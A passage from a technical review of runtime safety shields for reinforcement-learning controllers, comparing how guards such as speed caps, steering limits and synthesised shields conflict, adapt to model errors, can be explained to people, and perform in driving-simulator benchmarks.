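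The designer can solve this by calculating the speed cap with a braking deceleration of 3.2 m/s² instead of 4. Braking is then sufficient in any bend the steering guard permits, but the cap for 50 metres falls from 20 to about 18 m/s. Alternatively, the designer can keep the higher cap and lower the steering limit to 1.8 m/s², which rules out more bends and swerves.

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' guard has no such combined limit. Full braking with the wheels straight always satisfies its five rules, but in the bend it would take the car out of its lane. Rules that always permit some command may therefore not always permit a safe one.

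### A late brake bias and a steering guard

Limits can also conflict because one of them acts too late. In the earlier swerve example, the car travels at 20 m/s on a dry road and must move 2 metres sideways to pass an obstacle. The table shows the distance each manoeuvre needs if the next lane is free and the wheels turn immediately.

| Manoeuvre | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Full braking in the lane | 50 m |
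| Swerve at the guard's limit of 3 m/s² | 23 m |
| The same swerve with full braking | 20 m |
| Swerve at 7 m/s² without the guard | 15 m |

If the brake bias acts at 50 metres, the car never needs to swerve. In the RAIL example where only the collision cue was above zero, the trigger fired at just under 0.9 seconds to collision, or about 17 metres at this speed. At that distance, the car can avoid the obstacle only with the hard swerve, which the steering guard blocks.

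Each rule might look reasonable to its designer. Braking late avoids false alarms, which makes sense if the car can still steer around a real obstacle, and a strict steering limit does little harm if the brakes act early. A synthesis algorithm with both limits in its model would compute a shield that acts sooner, because 17 metres is too late. Engineers who write the transforms separately have to check for such combinations themselves.

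### When the most restrictive bound wins

When several rules restrict the command u, Patiño Idarraga and colleagues apply "the most restrictive admissible bound". This works for upper limits, but it ensures safety only if a lower command is always at least as safe as a higher one, which is not true on a level crossing or in a bend with little grip.

The principle also fails if a rule sets a lower limit. Suppose a designer adds a rule that keeps u at or above −0.5 when traffic is close behind, while the collision rule requires −0.8 or less. No value satisfies both, and neither limit is more restrictive than the other. The mine pump has the same problem when high water and methane occur together, because one rule requires the pump on and the other requires it off. In both cases, someone has to decide in advance which rule has priority.

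In one of Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' tests, the policy planned a path into the oncoming lane. They report that the guard stopped the car, so the trip ended in a timeout instead of a collision. No allowed command could get the car past the obstruction. They report that no allowed command remained at all, but full braking was still allowed. The guard can't propose a new path, so on a real road the outcome might depend on whether oncoming drivers stopped.

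Even two shields with complete proofs can conflict. Corsi and colleagues show this with a seven-state model (a to g). One shield keeps the system in states a to f, and the other keeps it in a to e and g. In state e, the first shield allows only the move to f and the second only the move to g, so together they allow no move. A car could face this problem if one shield steers it to the left of one obstacle and straight into a second.

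Corsi and colleagues solve it by treating e itself as unsafe. Their algorithm keeps only the commands that both shields allow, removes any state left without a command, and repeats this until every remaining state has one. They prove that the result is the most permissive shield that satisfies both requirements. The same method would work for hand-written transforms, but it needs a model of the car, and a designer may have written the rules by hand to avoid needing one.

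### How much each kind interferes

Corsi and colleagues point out that their shield is maximally permissive only relative to its grid. As in the earlier braking game, a coarse model makes a shield stricter.

The effect can be very large. Suppose the example car is 29 metres from a barrier and its controller updates every 0.1 seconds. The shield receives the exact speed, but the model records only which grid cell contains the gap. The table shows the highest speed at which each shield can still guarantee a stop by braking.

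| Shield | Highest speed at 29 m |
|---|---|
| Exact formula | 15.2 m/s |
| Synthesised, cells of 0.1 m | 14.8 m/s |
| Hand-tuned cap that assumes braking at 3 m/s² | 13.2 m/s |
| Synthesised, cells of 1 m | 10.8 m/s |
| Synthesised, cells of 10 m | 0.8 m/s |

With 10-metre cells, the algorithm has to assume that the gap is at the lower edge of its cell. Any movement could then take the car into the next cell, where the same assumption applies, so in the worst case the modelled gap shrinks by 10 metres every tenth of a second. The hand-tuned cap is calculated for brakes a quarter weaker than the real ones, but it uses the measured distance. It is therefore more permissive than the two coarser shields, and in this situation it is also safe.

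Smaller cells reduce the problem but need more computation. In Corsi and colleagues' experiments, the finest grid had about four times as many cells as the coarsest, and preparation time rose from about 3 to 19 minutes.

A rule can also be permissive because it is wrong. A two-second time-to-collision threshold, for example, allows unsafe actions above 16 m/s. The number of interventions is therefore a poor measure of a shield's quality unless we know whether the shield is safe.

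Minimal interference restricts when a shield intervenes, not which replacement command it chooses. Corsi and colleagues use the allowed command closest to the one the policy proposed, but note that this may not be best in the long run and that how to choose the best replacement is still an open problem.

### Proofs about the wrong model

Critics can object that a proof about a model guarantees nothing about a machine that behaves differently. A simulated moon landing in *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this. The lander's motion has eight continuous dimensions, so the researchers could not compute a provably correct shield. Instead, they used a two-dimensional grid and pretended that each action moves the lander by exactly one cell. The policy could already land safely, and the shield's task was to guide it towards a randomly placed landing pad.

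The lander landed safely on the pad in 87% of 200 runs when the shield's intervention strength was set suitably. That is useful for such a crude model, but this success rate is the only evidence for the shield, as it would be for a hand-tuned rule.

Four recent methods make the shield's model less rigid, so the shield can adapt to weaker brakes, new obstacles or a broken assumption. None of them can detect that the specification omits a harm.

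### Unknown quantities in the proof

Feng and colleagues leave uncertain quantities as symbols in the proof and narrow their possible values while the system runs. In one example, a train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown. If θ is at least θ_min and φ is at most φ_max, full braking at B always slows the train at a rate of at least θ_min B − φ_max.

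Suppose B is 4 m/s², and initially θ is known only to be at least 0.5 and φ at most 0.2 m/s². The guaranteed braking is then 1.8 m/s², so the train's speed cap with 50 metres left to stop is 13.4 m/s. If measurements raise the bound on θ to 0.9 and lower the bound on φ to 0.1 m/s², the guaranteed braking rises to 3.5 m/s² and the cap to 18.7 m/s. The proof doesn't have to be repeated, because it holds for any correct bounds. The proof must also show that tighter bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one.

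The method can handle quantities that change with position, such as the slope of a railway line. If the slope's effect on acceleration changes by at most 0.01 m/s² per metre and was 0.2 m/s² at a point 50 metres back, it is now at most 0.7 m/s², apart from measurement error.

Measurements are noisy, so each new bound has a small probability of being wrong. The shield deducts this probability from a fixed safety budget, for example one in ten million per trip. When the budget runs out, the shield keeps working with its existing bounds. A learned policy decides when to use the budget and which measurements to combine, but it must choose before it receives their values. Otherwise it could select the measurements that happen to permit the highest speed.

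Feng and colleagues tested the method in five simulated settings, with three training runs in each. Neither the adaptive shield nor a fixed one with cautious bounds allowed any crashes.

| Task | Return without shield | Return with fixed shield | Return with adaptive shield | Training crashes without shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on irregular tracks, low noise | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
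| Train on smoother tracks, high noise | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

The adaptive shield recovered most of the performance that the fixed shield lost. In the bridge task, the robot with the adaptive shield learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and search along the bank, while with the fixed shield it never learned to cross. The shield added at most 15% to the training time. Of the 32 statements that required proof, 27 needed at most trivial hints from a person. An experienced user of KeYmaera X could prove each of the others in under an hour.

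The simulators satisfied the shield's assumptions, so the absence of crashes does not fully answer the objection. In the θ example, those assumptions are that the relationship is linear, the noise follows the assumed distribution, and θ stays constant. If the brakes overheat halfway through a trip, θ falls, but the shield keeps its old bound and overestimates the braking.

### Obstacles discovered on the way

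Corsi and colleagues handle obstacles whose positions are not known in advance, which is a different gap in the model. Their robot sees 1 unit in each direction. Even the coarsest grid divides this area into 400 cells, any of which may contain an obstacle, so computing a shield for every arrangement would take 2⁴⁰⁰ calculations. Instead, they compute one shield for each cell. As the robot moves, they combine the shields for the occupied cells and remove the states that have no safe command.

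Tests of the method used 70 random navigation problems for each of three grids. The robot never hit an obstacle, which follows from the proof. Updating the shield was up to five times faster than computing a new one, but still took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step.

The robot's control cycle was 0.1 seconds, so many updates would come too late on a real machine. At its top speed of 0.4 units per second, the robot would cover 0.8 units in two seconds, most of the distance it can see. It could safely keep using the previous shield while it waits, because the obstacles do not move. This would slow it down, since it could not leave the area it had already seen.

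### Repairing a broken assumption

Georgescu and colleagues' method starts when the environment does something that the model excludes. In the mine, the original shield assumes that high water and methane never occur together. Its behaviour is undefined if they do. The new system checks the assumptions at every step and repairs the specification after a violation:

1. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they permit what has just happened.
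2. A synthesis algorithm tests whether a controller can still satisfy all the requirements.
3. If none can, the program weakens the requirements too, and the algorithm computes a new shield.

In the mine, the repaired rule requires pumping after high water only if there is no methane. Engineers can read the new rule and see what changed, which would be difficult if the system had only adjusted numbers in a neural network.

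They trained policies while the assumption held and then tested them in simulations that violated it. In ten runs, the policies with the adaptive shield always satisfied the repaired requirements, while those with the corresponding fixed shield never did. A fixed controller built from the repaired rules also satisfied the requirements every time, but its reward was lower (−1,018 against −765).

In the video game Seaquest, the shield was based on the assumption that a submarine uses oxygen at a constant rate, but in the tests the rate doubled once the oxygen fell to a certain level. The adaptive shield kept the submarine from running out of oxygen in every test, while the fixed shield failed every time. Two learning methods that use constraints instead of a shield also succeeded every time, but they scored about 20 points, compared with 59 for the adaptive shield.

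Georgescu and colleagues measured these success rates against the repaired requirements, so the rates don't show how often the shields met the original ones. In the mine, the new shield leaves the pump off while there is methane, so the mine may flood. Avoiding an explosion is probably the right priority, but the shield no longer guarantees the original requirements. In Seaquest, the repair kept the oxygen rule and gave up some of the requirements to reach divers.

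The method also pauses normal operation during a repair. That may be acceptable for a pump, but not for a car at 20 m/s. If the first sign of ice is that the brakes are weaker than assumed, the car may crash before the new shield is ready. The method therefore suits slow systems, or violations that do no immediate harm, better.

### Keeping the shield's numbers up to date

Sometimes engineers know that a machine has changed but forget to update its shield. Stolz and colleagues link the shield to the machine's other engineering models, so that a change in one model updates the shield automatically. If a vehicle's mass rises from 1 to 1.6 units, its braking distance mv²/(2F) grows by 60%, and the shield needs the new value.

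The shield was tested on a simulated vehicle among ten round obstacles. It was correct for a mass of 1 and a braking force of 2. Five trained policies ran for 100 episodes in each setting, with the mass varied from 0.4 to 1.6 and the braking force from 0.5 to 3.5. When the shield was not updated for these changes, collisions occurred mainly when the vehicle was heavy or its brakes were weak. With a braking force of 0.5, the vehicle needed four times the stopping distance used in the shield's calculations. Updating the shield eliminated the collisions in every setting.

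The updated shield intervened more often when the brakes were weak. Strong brakes allowed it to give the policy more freedom, and the vehicle then reached its goal more often. Retraining the policy as well usually made little difference, though Stolz and colleagues expect it to matter more for complicated machines.

The simulator supplied the exact mass and braking force, so the test shows that correct values restore the guarantee, but not that engineers will always have them. A workshop can record a heavier battery or a new set of brakes. Gradual brake wear affects the same formula but isn't recorded in the engineering models, so someone has to measure it before the shield can account for it.

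## What makes a shield interpretable

Wasif and colleagues describe the steering guard, brake bias and speed cap as interpretable. The word can mean at least four different things:

- **Reading.** A person can read the rule and understand what it states.
- **Predicting.** A person can work out what the shield will do in a given situation.
- **Tracing.** A person can find the cause of an intervention afterwards.
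- **Judging.** A person can tell whether the rule is right, so that it prevents the harm without blocking too much else.

A driver mostly needs to predict what the shield will do, an accident investigator needs to trace what it did, and an engineer who approves the shield needs to judge whether it is acceptable. The table applies the four tests to a speed cap, RAIL's learned choice among transforms, and a synthesised table of allowed actions.

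| | Speed cap | RAIL's choice | Synthesised table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Easy | Easy for each part | Easy for one entry, hopeless for all |
| Predicting | Exact, with a calculator | Only probabilities, which keep changing | Exact, by looking up the state |
| Tracing | Back to the measured distance | Back to the cues and a random draw | Back to an entry that gives no reason |
| Judging | Possible with some physics | Hard | Only through the specification and the model |

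### A readable rule can be wrong

The speed cap for a stationary obstacle, v = −aρ + √(a²ρ² + 2ad), fits on one line. Suppose a is 4 m/s², ρ is 0.5 seconds, and the cap slows a car to 4 m/s on an empty road. An investigator can calculate that the shield must have used a distance d of 4 metres and look for the sensor that reported it, but can't use the formula to find out why the sensor reported that distance.

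A rule can be easy to read and still be wrong. "Brake when the time to collision falls below 2 seconds" is even simpler than the cap, but with the same braking and reaction time it acts too late above 12 m/s. The floor in rule R5 is visible in the formula, but a reader has to try some speeds to notice that it permits too much lateral acceleration on a motorway. The advantage of a short rule is that one calculation can expose such a mistake for every situation at once, though someone still has to do that calculation.

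### RAIL's log and the random draw

Each part of RAIL is simple. It has three cues, three example transforms and a score for each transform, with nine learned weights in total. Wasif and colleagues call the design auditable because RAIL logs the active transform, its authority and all the scores at every step. RAIL also records the dominant cue, which contributes most to the risk score.

But RAIL draws the transform at random, and in the earlier example with a collision imminent, it picked the steering guard 27% of the time. The log could therefore show the collision cue as dominant and the steering guard as active, and an investigator would find no explanation beyond the random draw for why RAIL limited the steering when the danger was straight ahead. Choosing at random also contradicts Wasif and colleagues' claim that the design changes only the risky part of the command.

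RAIL's corrections are even harder to predict because its weights change with feedback. If the cues are again 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, RAIL chooses the speed cap, and the supervisor does not take over, RAIL counts this as a success and, with a step size of 0.1, raises the speed cap's score by about 0.11. After 20 such successes, the probability of choosing the speed cap in this situation rises from 12% to 54%, if the other weights stay the same. An engineer who studied the system before those successes would now predict the wrong transform. The authority also depends on a moving average of the risk score, so two identical situations can get different corrections if the risk scores in the preceding second differed.

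Most of this opacity comes from sampling the transform and updating the weights. If the developers froze the weights after training and always used the transform with the highest score, a person could predict the choice by comparing three sums. The system would still be difficult to judge, because the nine weights have no physical meaning that an engineer could check. Wasif and colleagues leave further tests of transparency with human operators to future work.

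### A table without reasons

A synthesised shield is often a large table that lists the allowed actions for each state. It is perfectly predictable, since anyone who knows the state can look up the allowed actions, but the table doesn't include the reasons for them. In the braking game, the entry for a gap of 10 and a speed of 5 allows only braking, and nothing in the table shows that holding the speed would require a gap of 15.

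Reading the whole table is impractical. One of the highway shields described below has 232,216 entries, which would take more than 64 hours to read at one per second. Nobody needs to check them individually, because the algorithm guarantees that they follow from the specification and the model. An engineer has to judge the specification and the model instead, which are much shorter, though experiments suggest that people judge specifications badly.

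*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis, describes a shield as "a sort of black box" for its user, and suggests accepting some unnecessary interventions in exchange for a more understandable rule. In the braking game, for example, a safe shield for speeds up to 13 could always allow braking and allow any other action only if the gap is at least seven times the new speed. This rule is easier to remember than the exact condition, d ≥ v′(v′ + 1)/2, but more restrictive. At a gap of 10, it lets the car hold a speed of only 1, while the exact condition allows 4.

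### Why shields make large decision trees

A decision tree is a compact way to write down a table. Each path through the tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the state, such as "Is the gap below 10?", and ends in a leaf that contains the answer. According to *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), this works less well for shields than for ordinary controllers because a controller needs only one action per state, while a shield has to list every safe action.

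In the braking game, a controller that always brakes is safe wherever safety is possible, and its decision tree is a single leaf. The shield's tree has to separate the states that allow all three actions from those that allow two, one or none. If each question in the tree can only compare the gap or the speed with a fixed number, each of these three boundaries is a staircase with 13 steps for gaps up to 100. The highway test has five actions, which gives 31 combinations of allowed actions.

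Better questions make the tree smaller. Three questions are enough for the whole braking game if they test whether the car could still stop after accelerating, after holding its speed and after braking. Rieder and colleagues let the user supply such questions, but writing them requires knowledge of the problem and moves some of the complexity into the questions, since each one contains a formula.

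### Explanations in three levels

Rieder and colleagues' main idea is to replace the single tree with several smaller ones that answer different questions. They first sort all states into four categories, using a threshold for the acceptable risk of each action:

- **Safe:** every action is within the threshold.
- **Critical:** some actions are within it and others are not.
- **Dangerous:** every action exceeds it, but no violation has happened yet.
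- **Unsafe:** a violation has already happened.

In their introductory example, a car is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. The operator wants to know why the car may not keep its speed. The explanation has three levels:

1. **The state.** The Level 1 tree covers all states. It classifies this one as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres.
2. **The actions.** The Level 2 tree covers only the states in that leaf. It shows that below 5 metres the shield allows only braking.
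3. **The consequences.** The Level 3 tree shows what could follow. If the car keeps its speed, it reaches position 5, and from there even braking leads to a collision within two steps.

Level 3 explains why an action is forbidden, which a table does not show. When outcomes are uncertain, the algorithm collects the most probable paths to a violation until their combined probability exceeds the risk threshold. In a test on a slippery grid with holes, the threshold was 7.5%. For one forbidden step north, the tree showed paths into a hole with a combined probability of 8%.

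### The highway results

In the highway test, a simulated car had to stay 20 metres from other vehicles, with no risk allowed. The table gives the sizes for two or three lanes, with a fixed speed or one that the car could change. The shield's size is the size of its look-up table, and a tree's size is its number of nodes, including questions and leaves.

| Road and speed | Look-up table | Single tree | Level 1 tree | Level 2 tree (average) |
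|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, changeable | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, changeable | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |

The appendix gives slightly different sizes for the last case, just under 70 nodes for Level 1 and an average of 36 for Level 2. With either set of sizes, most of the reduction comes from using a tree at all. Splitting the tree into levels reduces the number of nodes a person has to look at for one decision from 555 to about 100.

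This helps an investigator trace a decision more than it helps an engineer check the whole shield. The investigator needs one Level 2 tree, but the engineer needs all of them, and together they could have more nodes than the single tree. Level 2 trees can also differ greatly in size, which the averages don't show. For two lanes with changeable speed, one had 81 nodes and the others were small.

The number of nodes is a rough measure even of how hard a decision is to trace, because a person follows only one path through the tree. A tree with 555 nodes has 277 questions and 278 leaves, but if it is well balanced, each path has only eight or nine questions. Rieder and colleagues used tree size to measure explainability. They did not test the trees with people, but propose a user study as future work.

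The software learns a Level 2 tree when someone asks for it, and in the hardest case this took up to 3.6 seconds on average. A car travelling at 25 m/s covers 90 metres in that time, so the explanation would come too late for a driver. But each Level 2 tree depends only on a leaf of the Level 1 tree, so the developers could compute them all in advance.

### Shields as short programs

An algorithm can also produce a shield that is short from the start. A programmatic shield is a small program that runs alongside a neural policy and corrects its commands. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called Aegis and compares it with an earlier one, VRL.

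Both papers' approach is easiest to see in their shields for a quadcopter. Its state consists of an angle η and its rate of change ω. VRL's shield predicts the next state and evaluates a 15-term polynomial there, with terms from 8.35η⁴ down to −16.13. If the result is positive, the shield replaces the policy's command with −0.12η − 0.97ω. The polynomial is a barrier certificate, which proves that states where it is zero or less are safe, but a person can hardly predict its value without a computer.

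The Aegis shield has only three numbers. It calculates a safe command

k = −0.48η − 1.29ω

and outputs k if the policy's command differs from it by more than 0.59. Otherwise it leaves the policy's command unchanged. If η is 0.5 and ω is 0.2, k is about −0.5. A proposal of 0 passes, and the shield replaces a proposal of 0.3 with −0.5.

Aegis finds these numbers in four steps:

1. It approximates the machine's behaviour with a linear model.
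2. A standard method from control engineering provides a first formula for k.
3. The algorithm checks whether this formula alone would keep the machine safe from every permitted starting state. If not, it uses the states that fail to adjust the formula, and checks again.
4. It tries different thresholds in simulation, looking for one that prevents all violations with few unnecessary interventions.

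Shi and colleagues tested both methods on eight simulated systems, including quadcopters, pendulums, a platoon of four vehicles and a car that steers at constant speed. Each test had 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps. Without a shield, the policies violated their safety limits in 7.9% of runs on average. Neither method's shields allowed any violations.

| Average over eight systems | VRL | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
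| Extra running time | 2.76 s | 1.28 s |
| Extra memory | 3.34 MB | 0.85 MB |
| Interventions per 1,000 runs | 473 | 313 |
| Time to synthesise the shield | 337 s | 112 s |

The proportion of interventions that were necessary to prevent a violation was on average 10.2% higher with Aegis. However, the policies took an average of 23.6 steps to reach a steady state with an Aegis shield, compared with 13.3 steps without a shield.

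### Three numbers that nobody can judge by eye

Aegis shields are easy to read, predict and trace, but reading one does not show whether it is safe. In the pendulum example, the first formula for k used coefficients of −1.902 and 1.000, and the check found a starting state from which it could fail. The corrected formula passed with coefficients of −1.913 and 0.989, a difference of about 1%.

The threshold is even harder to judge. Aegis verifies the formula for k but selects the threshold from simulations, so the evidence that the complete shield works is mainly that the tests produced no violations. When Shi and colleagues replaced the optimised thresholds with random ones, changing only one number in each program, the average rose to 117 violations per 1,000 runs, compared with 79 without any shield.

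The programs also get longer as the system's inputs and outputs increase. The platoon has seven inputs and four outputs, so its linear formulas can have 28 coefficients. Both Aegis and VRL require a convex set of safe states. An obstacle in the middle of the road makes a hole in this set, so neither method could produce a shield for driving around it.

### Can people predict what a protected system will do?

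Research on shields for learned policies appears to include no user study of steering guards, brake biases or speed caps, and nobody seems to have tested whether people understand or supervise them better than other shields. In the racing study, 83 drivers reported how much control they felt they had, which does not measure understanding or supervision.

*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest experiment. It showed 270 people a simulated agent that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker interfered with its actions. Participants answered questions about what agents with and without a learned safety mechanism would do in a risky state, why, and whether they would succeed. One group saw estimates of risk and reward at single moments, another saw a graph summarising the agent's whole strategy, and a third saw the graph with the estimates added.

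| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agents | Correct answers, protected agents |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates at single moments | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Graph | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Graph with estimates | 60.4% | 77.4% |

With every type of explanation, people gave more correct answers about the protected agents than about the unprotected ones. But they had watched videos in which the unprotected agent failed under attack and the protected one succeeded, which may account for part of the difference. Every group received an explanation, so the study can't show how much the explanations helped overall.

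The participants also had to pick the safer of two agents. Depending on the safety mechanism, 80% to 90% chose correctly with the graph alone, and 70% to 90% did with both the graph and the estimates. With the estimates alone, the share ranged from 93% down to 40%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

Shefin and colleagues expected agents with a separate safety policy, which resembles a shield, to be easier to understand than an agent that had learned the task and safety together. With the combined explanation, people answered more questions correctly about the two agents with separate policies (81.1% and 78.9%) than about the jointly trained agent (72.2%). With the graph alone, they answered fewer correctly about one of these two than about the jointly trained agent, so the advantage is not consistent.

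An explanation can also be clear but inaccurate. The graph correctly predicted the agent's action in only 32% to 63% of cases. Rieder and colleagues avoid this problem with their Level 1 tree, which classifies every state exactly as the shield does.

### Can people tell whether a rule is right?

The evidence on how well people judge rules is more discouraging. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 people, some of them familiar with formal methods. The participants read rules in signal temporal logic, which resembles LTL but can also contain numbers and time limits. They had to decide whether the rules guaranteed that a robot following them would win a game of capture the flag without running into an opponent, allowed a loss, or could not be satisfied by any plan.

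On average, participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the rules were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to accept rules and were usually wrong about those that allowed the robot to lose. They were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. An engineer with the same tendency would tend to approve shields with dangerous gaps.

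Siu and colleagues presented rules to people as formulas, indented English text or decision trees, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the formats. This suggests that presenting a shield as a tree may not make it easier to understand, although the task differed from tracing a single intervention. People with more knowledge of formal methods did somewhat better. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people other than its authors.

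Training may help less than one would hope. In a follow-up paper, *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested active learning, in which people work through problems themselves. Average accuracy was 65%, with no significant difference between people who had no active learning, those who had it, and those who also received feedback.

People make mistakes in writing rules too. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) describes a multi-year study of misconceptions about LTL and notes that tools apply a misunderstood rule without any safeguard. According to a summary by Siu and colleagues, even students and researchers who knew LTL sometimes left out the operator G or added it by accident. Without its G, the rule "G (accelerate → X ¬brake)" applies only to the first step. A synthesis algorithm would then produce a shield that provably satisfies the rule as written but lets the car brake right after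 accelerating at any later step.

Software can help explain why a specification is too strict for any shield to satisfy. The method in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) searches for the shortest way the environment can force a violation. For the mine pump, an explanation could be that the water is high and methane is present at the same time. Some explanations are a fixed sequence of events, while in others the environment reacts to what the controller does. The paper leaves open whether a longer fixed sequence is better for a developer than a shorter one with reactions. The method does not help with a rule that is too weak, because a shield for such a rule exists. Siu and colleagues' participants usually missed this kind of mistake.

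## Measured effects on safety and task performance

Shields need testing because people often fail to notice that a safety rule is too weak. The most informative test runs the same policy in the same situations with and without the shield, and counts crashes and delays separately. The published tests of RAIL, the neuro-symbolic guard and several similar systems each meet only part of this standard.

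### RAIL in ordinary driving

Wasif and colleagues tested RAIL in MetaDrive on randomly generated roads with curves, junctions, roundabouts and other traffic. They trained each method with five random seeds, and the figures after ± in the table are standard deviations over those seeds. The two strongest earlier methods, HACO and HAIM-DRL, also learn from a human who steps in during training, but they don't use RAIL's transforms.

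| Method | Return | Violations per episode | Success rate | Violations in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with penalties | 384.56 | 0.87 ± 1.47 | 0.83 | 2,780 |
| HACO | 350.01 | 0.78 ± 0.85 | 0.83 | 30 |
| HAIM-DRL | 354.34 | 0.76 ± 0.28 | 0.85 | 30 |
| RAIL | 360.65 | 0.75 ± 0.03 | 0.85 | 29 |

RAIL had the fewest violations, but only 0.01 fewer per episode than HAIM-DRL. HAIM-DRL's results varied by 0.28 between seeds, so five seeds are too few to establish such a small difference. RAIL's results varied much less. This may matter more in practice, because a developer who trains the system once is less likely to end up with a policy that drives badly. HACO and HAIM-DRL had almost the same low number of violations during training as RAIL.

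Most of the violations were probably mild. An episode ends when the car collides or leaves the road, and the car reached the goal in 85% of RAIL's episodes, so collisions and road departures account for at most 0.15 violations per episode. By the paper's definitions, the other 0.60 must be lane departures in which the car stayed on the road.

In CARLA, another driving simulator, RAIL had more violations than HAIM-DRL (12.38 against 11.25) but a slightly higher success rate (0.41 against 0.38). Wasif and colleagues give no standard deviations for CARLA, so either difference could be chance. There is therefore no clear evidence that RAIL is safer than the best earlier method in ordinary driving.

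### RAIL under attack

The results under attack are much better. In one test, a simulated attacker changed the steering or longitudinal command by up to half its full range for five seconds out of every thirty. This imitates an intruder or a fault on the CAN bus, the network that connects a car's control units. The other test used the fake obstacle 4 metres ahead. An attack counted as successful if the car then collided or left the road.

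| Method | Altered commands: attack succeeded | Altered commands: human took over | Fake obstacle: attack succeeded | Fake obstacle: human took over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (standard reinforcement learning) | 62% | 85% | 23% | 21% |
| HACO | 75% | 90% | 29% | 24% |
| HAIM-DRL | 65% | 74% | 20% | 17% |
| RAIL | 34% | 37% | 11% | 3% |

RAIL roughly halved the success of both attacks and needed fewer human takeovers. But its curvature and LiDAR cues are designed to detect these two kinds of attack, whereas HACO and HAIM-DRL are training methods without a comparable detector. A simple alarm that hands control to a backup might have narrowed the gap.

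The altered commands also entered between the policy and the safety layer, so RAIL could still correct them. The test does not cover an intruder with access to the network behind the safety layer, who could alter commands after RAIL had corrected them.

Under altered commands, HACO completed 58% of episodes without a crash, yet 75% of attacked episodes ended in a crash. These rates add up to more than 100%, so they must refer to different sets of episodes. For example, some cars may have reached the goal before the first attack.

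### The test that RAIL still needs

Wasif and colleagues also changed or removed parts of RAIL one at a time:

| Version | Success rate | Violations per episode | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RAIL | 0.85 | 0.75 | 22.8 km/h |
| No time-to-collision cue | 0.67 | 1.02 | 22.5 km/h |
| No curvature cue | 0.78 | 0.80 | 22.7 km/h |
| No LiDAR cue | 0.83 | 0.77 | 23.3 km/h |
| Fixed transforms instead of the bandit | 0.79 | 1.10 | 19.7 km/h |
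| No penalty for shielding | 0.74 | 0.72 | 16.6 km/h |

The time-to-collision cue matters most, which fits with it being the only cue that can cross the risk threshold alone. With fixed transforms, RAIL had 1.10 violations per episode, more than HACO or HAIM-DRL, which used none of these transforms. A badly chosen transform may therefore be worse than none, though the paper does not describe how the fixed transforms were chosen.

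No version of RAIL omits the transforms, and none uses the steering guard, brake bias or speed cap alone, so the results don't show whether any of the three prevented violations. RAIL also replays risky moments and human takeovers more often during training, which could explain any improvement. Testing the trained policy with the transforms switched off could separate the two effects.

The low test speeds are another limitation. At 22.8 km/h, the example car needs only about 5 metres to stop, so these tests hardly involve the motorway problems that make steering limits and speed caps difficult.

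### The guard on unfamiliar scenes

The neuro-symbolic guard has a cleaner design because it leaves the policy unchanged. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues added it to TransFuser v6, a trained driving network that uses cameras, a laser scanner and radar. Their main benchmark, Fail2Drive, has 100 pairs of CARLA routes that average 219 metres in length. The routes in each pair have the same hazard on the same road, but one uses familiar objects and layouts while the other changes their appearance or arrangement. In one unfamiliar scene, the unguarded policy drove towards a painted wall as if it were open road, and the guard's radar channel detected the wall.

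The guarded policy was run with three seeds on every route. Bench2Drive, a second benchmark, contains situations the policy already handles well. Success rate is the share of routes the car completes cleanly. Driving Score measures progress along the route, with a deduction for every infraction.

| Test | Success rate, unguarded | Success rate, guarded | Driving Score, unguarded | Driving Score, guarded |
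|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail2Drive, unfamiliar scenes | 70.7% | 81.3% | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Fail2Drive, familiar scenes | 93.3% | 92.3% | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| Bench2Drive | 99.0% | 94.8% | 94.5 | 89 |

On unfamiliar scenes, the guard raised the success rate by 10.6 percentage points, a large gain for a few rules that need no training. This gave the guarded policy the highest success rate among the leading learned drivers on the benchmark's leaderboard. A rule-based planner with perfect information from the simulator reached 95.3%, so much of the remaining gap may come from perception and planning, which the guard cannot improve.

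On familiar scenes the guard did some damage. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues regard the Bench2Drive result as confirmation that the policy keeps its competence, but the share of failed routes rose from 1.0% to 5.2%. Whether the guard raises the overall success rate depends on how often the car meets unfamiliar hazards. With the losses from Fail2Drive's familiar scenes, they would have to occur on about 9% of routes for the guard to break even. With the losses from Bench2Drive, the figure is about 28%. Real trips may well contain fewer. This calculation treats a delayed car and a crashed car as equal failures, however, and the guard mainly exchanges crashes for delays:

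| Share of routes with | Unguarded | Guarded |
|---|---|---|
| A collision with a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| A collision with a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| A collision with a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| A minimum-speed infraction | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The three kinds of collision fell by a combined 12 percentage points, while timeouts rose by 5 to 8 points. The guard therefore prevented roughly two collisions for each additional timeout.

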